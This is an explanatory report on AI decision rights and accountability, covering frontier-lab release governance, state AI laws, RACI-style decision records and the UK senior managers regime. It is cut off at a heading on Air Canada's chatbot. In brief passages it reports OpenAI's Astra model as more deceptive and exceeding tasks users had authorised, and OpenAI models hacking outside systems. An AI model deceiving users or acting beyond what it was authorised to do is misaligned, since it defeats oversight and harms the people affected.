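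Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks' published commitments, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its commitments and that scoring involves judgement. A developer with a low score might be careful but publish little. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework for regulators. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

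### A skipped approval and a reversed dismissal

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India, before the model's public release. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases, but it had not approved this one.

OpenAI's independent directors learned of Microsoft's test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Altman had not mentioned the test at the meeting. Microsoft had been able to start a release even though the joint board had the power to approve releases, and the directors could not question a decision they did not know about.

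On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety.

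The episode bears on the last step in OpenAI's release process, although the dispute was not about whether to release a model. The directors had formal authority over the chief executive, but the employees and Microsoft had much of the real authority, because the company could hardly operate without them. A board that reversed a popular release might face similar pressure. If it could cite a specific test result, it would have a better chance of prevailing than the 2023 board, which gave only vague reasons. The Delaware terms may also help, because they give a state official a reason to ask whether the safety committee can use its powers.

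### Astra

OpenAI's rules for the Critical threshold had their first real test in 2026. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches that threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, eWeek reported. The new monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to reach Critical.

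The pause is evidence that the framework, or the concern behind it, influenced what OpenAI did. But pausing one run is a smaller step than halting development, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group gives a recommendation on any change to the framework, and the chief executive or his designate decides. So the person the threshold was meant to restrain could help redefine it. In OpenAI's defence, it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and rules for an unfamiliar danger need revision as evidence arrives.

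The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Whether the team still exists matters because the Safety Advisory Group needs people to test models and write the reports it reviews.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

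It is not publicly clear who made the decision. The 2025 framework assigned it to Altman or his designate, but Jain explained only the reason for it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, or managers may have withdrawn the model before the group gave a formal view. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an identifiable decision owner and a stop that someone has used. The shelving shows that someone has used a stop, but does not identify who owned the decision.

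It is still the best evidence that OpenAI's internal process can prevent a release, since the company gave up a planned launch in a competitive market. But the delay was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That month OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Safety staff who left

Every decision-maker in OpenAI's process relies on what safety staff report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the warnings reached people with authority, who chose not to act on them.

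David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned from OpenAI and published an essay on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and it had shelved a model days earlier, which lends that reply some support.

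Later that month Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, responded to several allegations. They denied leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni had worked with outside safety groups, and they maintained that this was within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Wang had opened a sensitive message using access to an executive's email that the IT department had failed to remove, and she reported it within minutes.

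The letter gives only the researchers' version. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control who reads an executive's email and what leaves the company, particularly during an investigation of a security incident like the one Korbak was working on with outsiders. A manager could reasonably think that good intentions do not excuse a breach of confidentiality. An outsider cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the internal policies and messages.

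The letter does identify a gap in the rules on who may authorise what, and both sides have an interest in closing it. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was developing its policies for working with outside investigators during the investigation. Balesni believed that board members and senior executives supported his talks with other companies. If nobody has written down who may approve sharing a document, an employee who receives informal encouragement can later find that it did not count as permission. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

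Dismissing testers could also affect release decisions indirectly. A tester who fears for her job may soften her description of a worrying result, and the Safety Advisory Group would then read a weaker warning without knowing she had softened it.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes much of its wording.

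| Layer | Who acts | What they do | Does it assign the release decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teams that run the controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems | No, although they may operate the controls that stop a model |
| 2 | An internal team | Ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | No, it checks layer 1 |
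| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work | No, it checks from outside |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversees the work, receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company fixes problems | No, but it comes closest |

None of the four layers decides whether to release a model, so the accord leaves that choice to each company. The fourth layer could amount to a veto if "ensure" means that the committee may hold back a model until managers fix a problem, but "ensure" could also mean that the committee asks about the problem at its next quarterly meeting. OpenAI's committee can already hold back a model under the Delaware terms, but another signatory could adopt the weaker reading without obviously breaking its commitment.

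The accord's main contribution is to separate the people who run the controls from those who check them. The median company in SaferAI's study had no internal audit involvement, so if the signatories follow through, many managers would face questions they do not face now. An external evaluator could also tell the board something the chief executive would prefer to leave out.

Signatories would face little formal consequence for ignoring the agreement. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump described it as morally binding and told companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

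The federal government has a separate, similarly voluntary role before release. A June 2026 executive order lets it vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release (Newsday, 2026). Developers can decline to take part, so the arrangement gives officials information and perhaps influence, but no power to block a release.

### Three state laws and a European code

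California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model, but the company still chooses who makes that decision. The company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

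New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

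Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's law, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is the most specific about people. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its eighth commitment covers the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, and distinguishes four roles:

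- **Oversight**: a supervisory body, such as a committee of the board, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- **Ownership**: senior executives, such as the head of research or of product, manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring**: at least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and monitors them. This person must not also run research or product development.
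- **Assurance**: an internal or external auditor checks that the arrangements work and reports to the supervisory body.

These roles resemble the accord's four layers, but the code also assigns ownership of a risk to particular executives and keeps the executive who monitors them out of the business that creates the risk. Under that rule, a Responsible Scaling Officer who is also Anthropic's chief science officer could not fill the monitoring role, though he could own a risk that someone else monitors. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code does not specify which executive makes that judgement or what happens if the chief risk officer disagrees.

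Suppose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found a model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway. Overruling the group would not in itself break California's law, because OpenAI's framework allows it. But the state could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise in the *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI could answer that the chief executive had judged the risk acceptable, as he was entitled to. The group's written recommendation would be the state's best evidence that his judgement was unreasonable.

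New York would face much the same argument. In Illinois, an auditor might find the disagreement in the company's records, but perhaps not until months after the release. Under the European code, OpenAI has to document why it considers the risks acceptable, and regulators could compare that document with the group's recommendation. In each place, an outside body could make OpenAI explain the decision only after the chief executive had made it.

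## Writing down who may make each decision

Outsiders could not tell who at OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can spare its own staff that confusion with a decision record, a written entry stating who may make, block, stop and answer for one kind of decision. A full record has eleven entries:

- the decision and its limits
- who proposes it
- who decides
- whom the decider must consult
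- who can veto it beforehand
- who can stop or reverse it afterwards
- who settles disputes
- who deputises
- when the decision expires
- what triggers a new decision before then
- who answers for it, and to whom

The limits matter because people often fight over one decision that is really several. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026) describes a medical technology company whose chief executive, head of human resources and business unit leaders all believed they controlled headcount. The executives settled the dispute by splitting the decision. The finance chief approves the yearly budget, the head of human resources proposes the total, and unit leaders fill the posts already approved. Decisions about the lender's cut-off are split in a similar way. Under its charter, only large changes go to the committee, so small ones need a separate record.

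If no one is named to propose a decision, it may never reach the person who could make it. *Great decisions* (Blenko and Davis-Peccoud, 2011) describes a mining company where headquarters and a regional vice president each waited for the other to propose a structure for a new department.

A veto needs limits too. Blenko and Davis-Peccoud also describe a medical device company whose regulatory staff had to approve marketing brochures and ended up objecting to the colours. The company then limited them to approving the text. Likewise, the lender's compliance officer can veto a cut-off because of the gap in approval rates, but not just because she dislikes it.

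It is easy to forget to name a deputy until the person who makes the decision is away. If only the compliance officer can suspend the model and she takes two weeks' holiday, a faulty version could score 8,000 applications before she returns.

### RACI and RAPID

Many companies already use a RACI matrix, a grid with decisions or tasks down the side and people across the top. Letters in the grid show who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. According to Greer and colleagues, each decision should have only one accountable person, who makes the final decision.

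Users do not always know this. When the same researchers polled 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years, the partners split evenly on whether the accountable person or the responsible person had the final say. One partner said both words translate into the same word in his language. "Responsible" often means the person who does the work, but Greer and colleagues use it for the two to four people who debate the options with the decider.

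Some consultancies sell alternatives that explicitly name the decider. In Bain's *RAPID® Decision Making*, the letters of RAPID stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* recommends a similar scheme called DARE, which has deciders, advisers, recommenders and "execution stakeholders". Only the deciders get a vote. The table applies RACI and RAPID to a large change in the lender's cut-off.

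| Part in the decision | RACI | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst forecasts the effects and drafts the proposal | Responsible | Recommend |
| The compliance officer checks the ten-point limit | Consulted | Agree |
| Reviewers describe the cases they see | Consulted | Input |
| The committee votes | Accountable | Decide |
| An engineer changes the setting | Responsible | Perform |
| The sales director hears the result | Informed | No role |

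RAPID separates the analyst from the engineer, as Fama and Jensen separated initiation from implementation. It also distinguishes the compliance officer, whose agreement the proposal needs, from reviewers who only give their views. But if the recommender and the person in the "agree" role cannot reconcile their views, the decider makes the final call. The lender's compliance officer can refuse a breach of the ten-point limit even if all seven committee members want it. Neither tool has a letter for that power, or for the power to stop a system already in use.

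There is little evidence that one set of letters leads to better decisions than another. Bain and McKinsey are promoting their own tools, and the published cases are mostly client stories. Greer and colleagues, who also advise companies, blame misuse more than the tool. Writing a short description of each role, as they advise, would help with any of the three tools.

### The loan matrix in HADA

A published RACI matrix for loan decisions shows how much the word "accountable" can leave unclear. In *HADA*, Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) present software that lets a bank's staff and customers question and adjust a lending model in ordinary language. They built a prototype around a public dataset of 614 loan applications and tested it with scripted conversations. Their matrix covers eight activities.

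| Activity | Accountable | Responsible | What "accountable" means here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the bank's quarterly targets | Chief credit officer | Chief credit officer | The right to decide |
| Set the model's target | Chief credit officer | Business manager | The right to decide, although the business manager gives the instruction in the demonstration |
| Improve the model | Data scientist | Data scientist | The right to choose data and methods |
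| Approve deployment | Business manager | Business manager | The right to decide, although the list of roles gives the chief credit officer "final sign-off" |
| Decide one loan | Business manager | The software | Taking the blame |
| Audit one loan | Audit manager | Audit manager | A duty to check, with read-only access |
| Handle an ethics concern | Value and ethics manager | Value and ethics manager | The right to decide which data the model may use |
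| Create work tickets | The software | The software | Neither, since nobody can call software to account |

The business manager is accountable for each loan but does not see the applications. In the demonstration, the software collects a customer's details and approves him for $14,000 without involving her. She approved the version of the model that made the decision, and she can fairly answer for that. But the matrix has no row for overturning a single result, so she has no stated power to change the outcome of a loan she is accountable for.

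The approval row conflicts with the list of roles. In the matrix, the business manager approves a deployment and the chief credit officer is only informed, but the list gives both the right to approve new versions. If they disagreed, an engineer could cite the same document in support of either.

In the demonstration, the value and ethics manager also gets involved too late. The data scientist adds the customer's ZIP code to the model because it reduces expected losses, and asks the software to stress this benefit so that the business manager will approve sooner. The business manager approves at once. The value and ethics manager, who under the matrix is only "informed" of deployments, takes up the issue after a customer complains that ZIP codes can stand in for income or ethnicity. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta wrote the flaw into the script on purpose, so the story is not evidence of how real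 bankers behave, but their matrix would permit this sequence.

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta list the lack of kill switches as one of three problems that hinder responsible use of AI, but no row covers stopping the model. When the ethics manager decides to remove ZIP codes, the software opens a ticket to retrain the model. Nobody suspends the flawed version or returns to the earlier one, which did not use ZIP codes. The business manager approves deployments, so she would presumably have to approve the corrected version too, and the model could keep using ZIP codes until she did.

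The customer was told that an ethics committee would review his complaint and that he would hear the result. But the ethics manager decides alone, and the matrix does not list customers among the people to inform about an ethics concern.

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta present the matrix as one illustrative arrangement, and a bank could quickly add the missing rows. Their prototype stores the assignments with the model, so the software can send each request to whoever holds the relevant role. This feature is worth copying because it may work better than a separate spreadsheet. Greer and colleagues describe an e-commerce company where managers wrote thousands of rows of RACI assignments that teams opened once and never looked at again.

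### Choosing the decider

#### One person or a group

Decisions are usually faster when one person makes them. At one medical technology company, the chief executive was supposed to make the final decision about a new executive post with four colleagues in the room. Instead, all 12 members of the executive team attended, argued for 90 minutes and left without a decision.

A group makes more sense when no one person knows enough, as with the lender's cut-off. Bain accepts a group as decider if the group agrees in advance how to resolve disagreements, for example by majority vote or by giving the chair the final say. The lender's committee votes by majority, but it can split 3–3 if one of its seven members is absent, so the record should state that a tie leaves the cut-off unchanged.

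Having a committee decide individual loans would take too much staff time. Reviewing the 20,000 borderline cases at ten minutes each takes about 3,300 hours a year with one reviewer per case, and would take more than 23,000 with a committee of seven.

#### The business owner or an independent officer

The head of credit risk knows the loan book and has to live with the results, which are reasons to let her decide, but her lending targets are a reason not to. An independent risk officer has no such targets but may be too cautious, because people notice when a loan defaults but seldom hear about a good customer the lender turned away.

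A company can divide a decision between managers and independent staff. Blenko and Davis-Peccoud describe a retail bank where finance and risk staff had to approve every direct-mail campaign, even a repeat of an earlier one. The bank replaced most of these approvals with guidelines. Marketing managers could then decide for themselves unless they wanted something outside the guidelines, such as a new offer. The finance and risk staff still set the limits but no longer delayed routine work.

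In Corporate Compliance Insights, the security executive Diana Kelley proposes a similar split for AI that affects employees. She would let business leaders act quickly when the effects are small and reversible, but require approval from other departments when a decision could seriously affect someone's livelihood. She also warns against defining the boundary too loosely, because teams then argue during an incident about who is in charge. The wording "significant changes to the cut-off" would lead to that argument, but the head of credit risk can check a number such as "more than 1,000 results in twelve months".

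#### Central or local

Local staff often know things that headquarters does not. Greer and colleagues would let a plant manager decide on a moderate equipment purchase, and Bain advises placing the decider as close as possible to where people will carry out the decision. By that reasoning, a reviewer who has read an applicant's file should decide the borderline loan.

The cut-off is different because it applies to everyone. If each branch chose its own, two people with the same score could get different answers. A branch might have a good reason to want a different cut-off, such as knowing that the town's main employer is about to close, but it can report that to the committee without having a vote. Local vetoes can also block a decision that has to be uniform. When a telecommunications company wanted one worldwide contract for its largest customers, every local legal office assumed that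 its agreement was required. The company broke the deadlock by acknowledging the offices' concerns and making clear that it might go ahead anyway.

MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts decisions by how clearly the data determine the answer and how much harm a mistake would do. This can help a company set limits on what local staff may decide. At a lender, any reviewer could correct a typing error in an address, because the correction is clear and easy to reverse. Departing from the score for an applicant with an unusual income takes judgement, and refusing her might do lasting harm, so the lender may want written reasons.

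### Decisions that the law assigns

Companies cannot always choose who makes a decision. Health insurers in the United States often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before or after they agree to pay for it, a process called utilization review. *California SB 1120* (2024), a state law archived by AGORA, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on those grounds.

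The law also fills in several other entries of a decision record:

- The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.
- Most decisions about future or current care are due within five business days, and urgent ones within 72 hours.
- A written denial to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.
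- The reply must explain how the patient can file a grievance.
- A medical director must ensure that the insurer's review process complies with the law.

A doctor who receives a denial therefore knows whom to call, but the lender's applicants would not get a name if the model rejected them automatically.

California lets the insurer choose the clinicians, who can be employees or contractors, and decide how many requests each one handles. The insurer also chooses the AI tool and writes the medical criteria, although the criteria must follow clinical principles and health plans must file their procedures with the regulator. The law does not expressly give anyone the right to suspend a faulty tool. The medical director would be the obvious choice, but the insurer would have to put that in writing. The law also sets no minimum time for reviewing a denial, so it cannot by itself prevent clinicians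 from signing denials within seconds.

Other states followed. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) summarises laws that four states, including Arizona and Nebraska, passed in 2025. Fox News reported the details of Arizona's law. *AI health insurance laws* (RISE, 2026) and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) describe seven more from 2026.

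| Law | In force from | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed in 2025 | AI output cannot be the only basis for a denial |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A licensed physician must review each denial and use independent judgement |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may make the first review, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision |
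| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | AI cannot decide alone, and insurers must certify their safeguards every year |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve a denial |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer of a denial must use independent medical judgement |
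| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person must make or review each decision to pay a claim at a cheaper billing code |

These laws all restrict automated decisions, but they differ in how far they specify who decides. Washington's rule identifies who may deny care. A rule that only bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial lets them choose how else to decide. Maryland's HB 820, also from 2025, is mostly about information. It specifies what an AI tool must take into account and, according to the American Medical Association, requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions.

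In *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), the Washington State Legislature gave as a reason to act its finding that "it is not always transparent who the decision maker is". The bill requires a denial notice to give the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the decision, but not a name or telephone number, so it identifies the decision maker less directly than California does. It is clearer about approvals, which it expressly allows algorithms to make, though a denial requires a clinician.

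Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, an insurers' trade group, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal rules takes time away from getting patients the right care (*Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*). The state laws also don't cover many patients. Most workers with insurance through their employer are in self-funded plans, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, which could leave other patients without these protections too.

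Clinicians who have the authority to decide may still not feel free to disagree with software. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the state's governor vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override software that advises them on care.

The lender could copy California's rule and let only a person refuse a loan, but if it refuses 80,000 of its 200,000 applicants a year and each reviewer can handle 5,000 cases, it would need at least 16 reviewers instead of four. It might instead keep the automatic refusals and have a person review any that applicants complain about, because it judges that a wrongly refused loan does less harm than wrongly refused surgery.

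### The lender's completed record

The record below keeps the automatic refusals and adds a review manager, who supervises the four reviewers. The word in brackets shows whether an entry came from the ethics framework, a checklist or the committee's charter, or whether the lender had to add it.

| Entry | Large change to the cut-off | One borderline loan | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and limits | Changes that together alter more than 1,000 results in twelve months (charter) | One application with a score in the borderline band (added) | Suspending the model or a setting, and returning to the previous cut-off (charter) |
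| Who proposes | Head of credit risk, with an analyst's forecast (added) | The applicant, by applying (added) | Anyone on the staff can raise the alarm (added) |
| Who decides | Committee, by a majority of its seven members (charter) | The reviewer who receives the case (checklist) | Compliance officer (charter) |
| Whom to consult | Review manager, and the engineer who will make the change (added) | The applicant, if a document is missing or unclear (added) | Nobody (added) |
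| Who can veto | Compliance officer, if the gap in approval rates would pass ten points (framework) | Nobody (added) | Nobody (charter) |
| Who can stop or reverse | Compliance officer (charter) | A second reviewer, after a complaint (added) | Committee, by voting to restart (charter) |
| Who settles disputes | Chief executive, in writing, or the board's risk committee if the compliance officer is involved (charter) | Review manager (added) | Board's risk committee (charter) |
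| Deputy | A vice-chair for the chair, and a compliance colleague for the compliance officer (added) | Another reviewer (added) | A compliance colleague or, out of hours, the engineer on duty (added) |
| Expiry | Twelve months (added) | An approval lapses after 30 days if the applicant does not accept (added) | Committee must vote within two working days (added) |
| What triggers a new decision | A monthly gap above ten points (checklist) | New facts about income or debts (added) | Reason to think the model endangers applicants' rights (checklist) |
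| Who answers to whom | Chair to the board's risk committee (charter) | Reviewer to the review manager (added) | Compliance officer to the board's risk committee (added) |

Ten of the 33 entries came from the charter, three from checklists and one from the framework. The lender had to add the other 19. Ten of those concern the borderline loan, because the committee's charter deals with models and settings rather than individual loans. A lender with a fuller charter would have fewer entries to add.

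Only the framework's single entry gives anyone a veto. The lender had to fill gaps in the checklist entries. The item on approval rates required only a monthly report, so the lender added that a gap above ten points sends the cut-off back to the committee. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight left it to the lender to choose the reviewers and give them the power to approve or refuse a loan.

Writing "nobody" is useful in three entries. If the veto entry for an emergency shutdown were left blank, the engineer on duty might wait for the head of credit risk to agree. The lender can let him act alone because a mistake would do little harm. If he suspends a sound cut-off for one working day, the model scores about 800 applications with the previous cut-off. Restarting a faulty model could do more damage, so the committee makes that decision.

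A setting that expires also needs a default for when nobody renews it. If the committee forgets to renew the cut-off after twelve months, the model still has to score the next application. The lender could keep the existing cut-off but forbid any further change until the committee votes.

Senior managers should avoid filling in the table alone. Greer and colleagues describe a marketing executive who drew up decision rights herself and handed them to her staff, several of whom ignored them. The reviewers and the engineer will probably know things that the chief executive does not, such as who is awake when the model fails at night. Before adopting the record, the lender could ask the engineer, the compliance officer and the head of credit risk separately who may suspend the model on a Saturday. If they give different names, the record needs another draft.

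## Making a named person or company answer for the decision

The bottom row of the lender's record requires each reviewer to answer to the review manager for borderline loans. Although the record has a name in every box, the reviewer answers for very little if the manager sees only how many cases each reviewer closes in a day. She can then hold a reviewer to account for being slow, but not for refusing someone on poor grounds, because she would never find out.

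To act as a forum in Bovens's sense, the review manager would need to see the application, the model's score and the reviewer's written reasons. She would also need the power to do something about a bad decision, such as reversing it or taking the reviewer off such cases.

A company's own forums also lose power over people who leave. If the committee's chair moves to another firm before anyone notices a fault, the board can no longer reduce her bonus. Regulators can pursue people after they leave, and Britain's financial regulators have had a system for doing so since 2016.

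### The UK's senior managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime dates from a time of low confidence in financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, as the UK government recounts in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, its April 2026 response to a consultation on changing the rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, enforce it. Curvestone AI's *The Senior Managers Regime and AI*, a software vendor's guide, divides the part that covers senior managers into four:

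- **Senior management functions**: top jobs, such as chief executive, that only people approved by the regulator may hold.
- **Statements of responsibilities**: a document for each senior manager that sets out what she is responsible for.
- **The duty of responsibility**: each senior manager has to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in her area.
- **Conduct rules**: standards of personal behaviour. One requires senior managers to delegate only to suitable people and to oversee what those people do.

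Suppose the invented lender were a British bank. It raises its cut-off, the gap in approval rates reaches 13 points, and nobody acts for six months. The FCA concludes that the bank broke the regulator's rules on treating customers fairly. To penalise a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, the FCA would have to prove that the bank broke a rule, that she was responsible at the time for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that she did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

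The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator. A law Parliament passed in 2013 would have required a senior manager to show that she had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced that rule before it took effect. The change protects managers whose firms broke the rules despite their efforts. It also makes cases harder to prove when a firm keeps poor records, which gives a careless manager some reason to write little down.

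What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including what the manager knew or should have known. If she saw the 13-point gap in a monthly report and restored the old cut-off that week, the FCA would struggle to prove its case. If she left six reports unread, the FCA would find much of its proof in the bank's own files. If nobody had produced reports, the argument would be about whether she should have asked for them.

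People at the bank might also disagree about which senior manager was responsible. The head of credit risk may not hold a senior management function but may report to a chief risk officer who does. The regime has no function dedicated to AI, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations function. But a cut-off is a lending policy as well as a computer setting, so the bank could make the operations chief responsible for whether the model works as specified and the risk chief responsible for which scores lead to a refusal. If their statements of responsibilities are vague, each can argue that the other was responsible for the cut-off.

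### What the FCA has published on AI

Members of Parliament found it too unclear how these rules apply to AI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised the regulators for what it called a "wait and see" approach, as BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

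The FCA says its existing rules cover AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a 2024 update explaining how the senior managers regime and its consumer protection rules apply to it.

In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that no firm argued for changing the accountability model, though firms said clearer guidance would give them more confidence to adopt AI. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they have taken reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous.

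The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms and its work with them on testing AI. Governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)).

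The committee wanted clarity, and the FCA met its deadline, but in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle says the October findings do little to explain what the regulator expects. That is a fair complaint from anyone advising managers who could be fined personally. But if the FCA published a complete list of reasonable steps, managers could treat it as a checklist and ignore any danger it left out. The FCA could reduce the uncertainty by working through hard cases, such as whether a manager who relied on a provider's own test results had done enough.

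HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry object to making managers answer for systems they do not fully understand, and that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how much managers must understand. A senior manager at the lender could not explain every calculation behind one applicant's score, and the model's designers might struggle to do so too. But she can find out how often the model is wrong about recent arrivals and who can switch it off, and she needs both facts to decide whether to keep using it.

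### Penalties so far

No senior manager is publicly known to have been penalized over a firm's use of AI. That may be because managers have behaved well or because investigations take years, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence either way.

The closest precedent involves an ordinary IT project. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly, and had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepted an AI provider's claims without checking them might face similar criticism.

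The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, almost 600 times the personal fine. Even so, the personal fine may influence managers more. A bank can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and pass it on to shareholders, but FCA rules forbid a firm to pay a fine that the FCA has imposed on one of its staff. The Mills Review, quoted by A&O Shearman, similarly argues that personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise pursue growth at all costs in a technological arms race and treat sanctions as a priced risk.

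### Air Canada's chatbot

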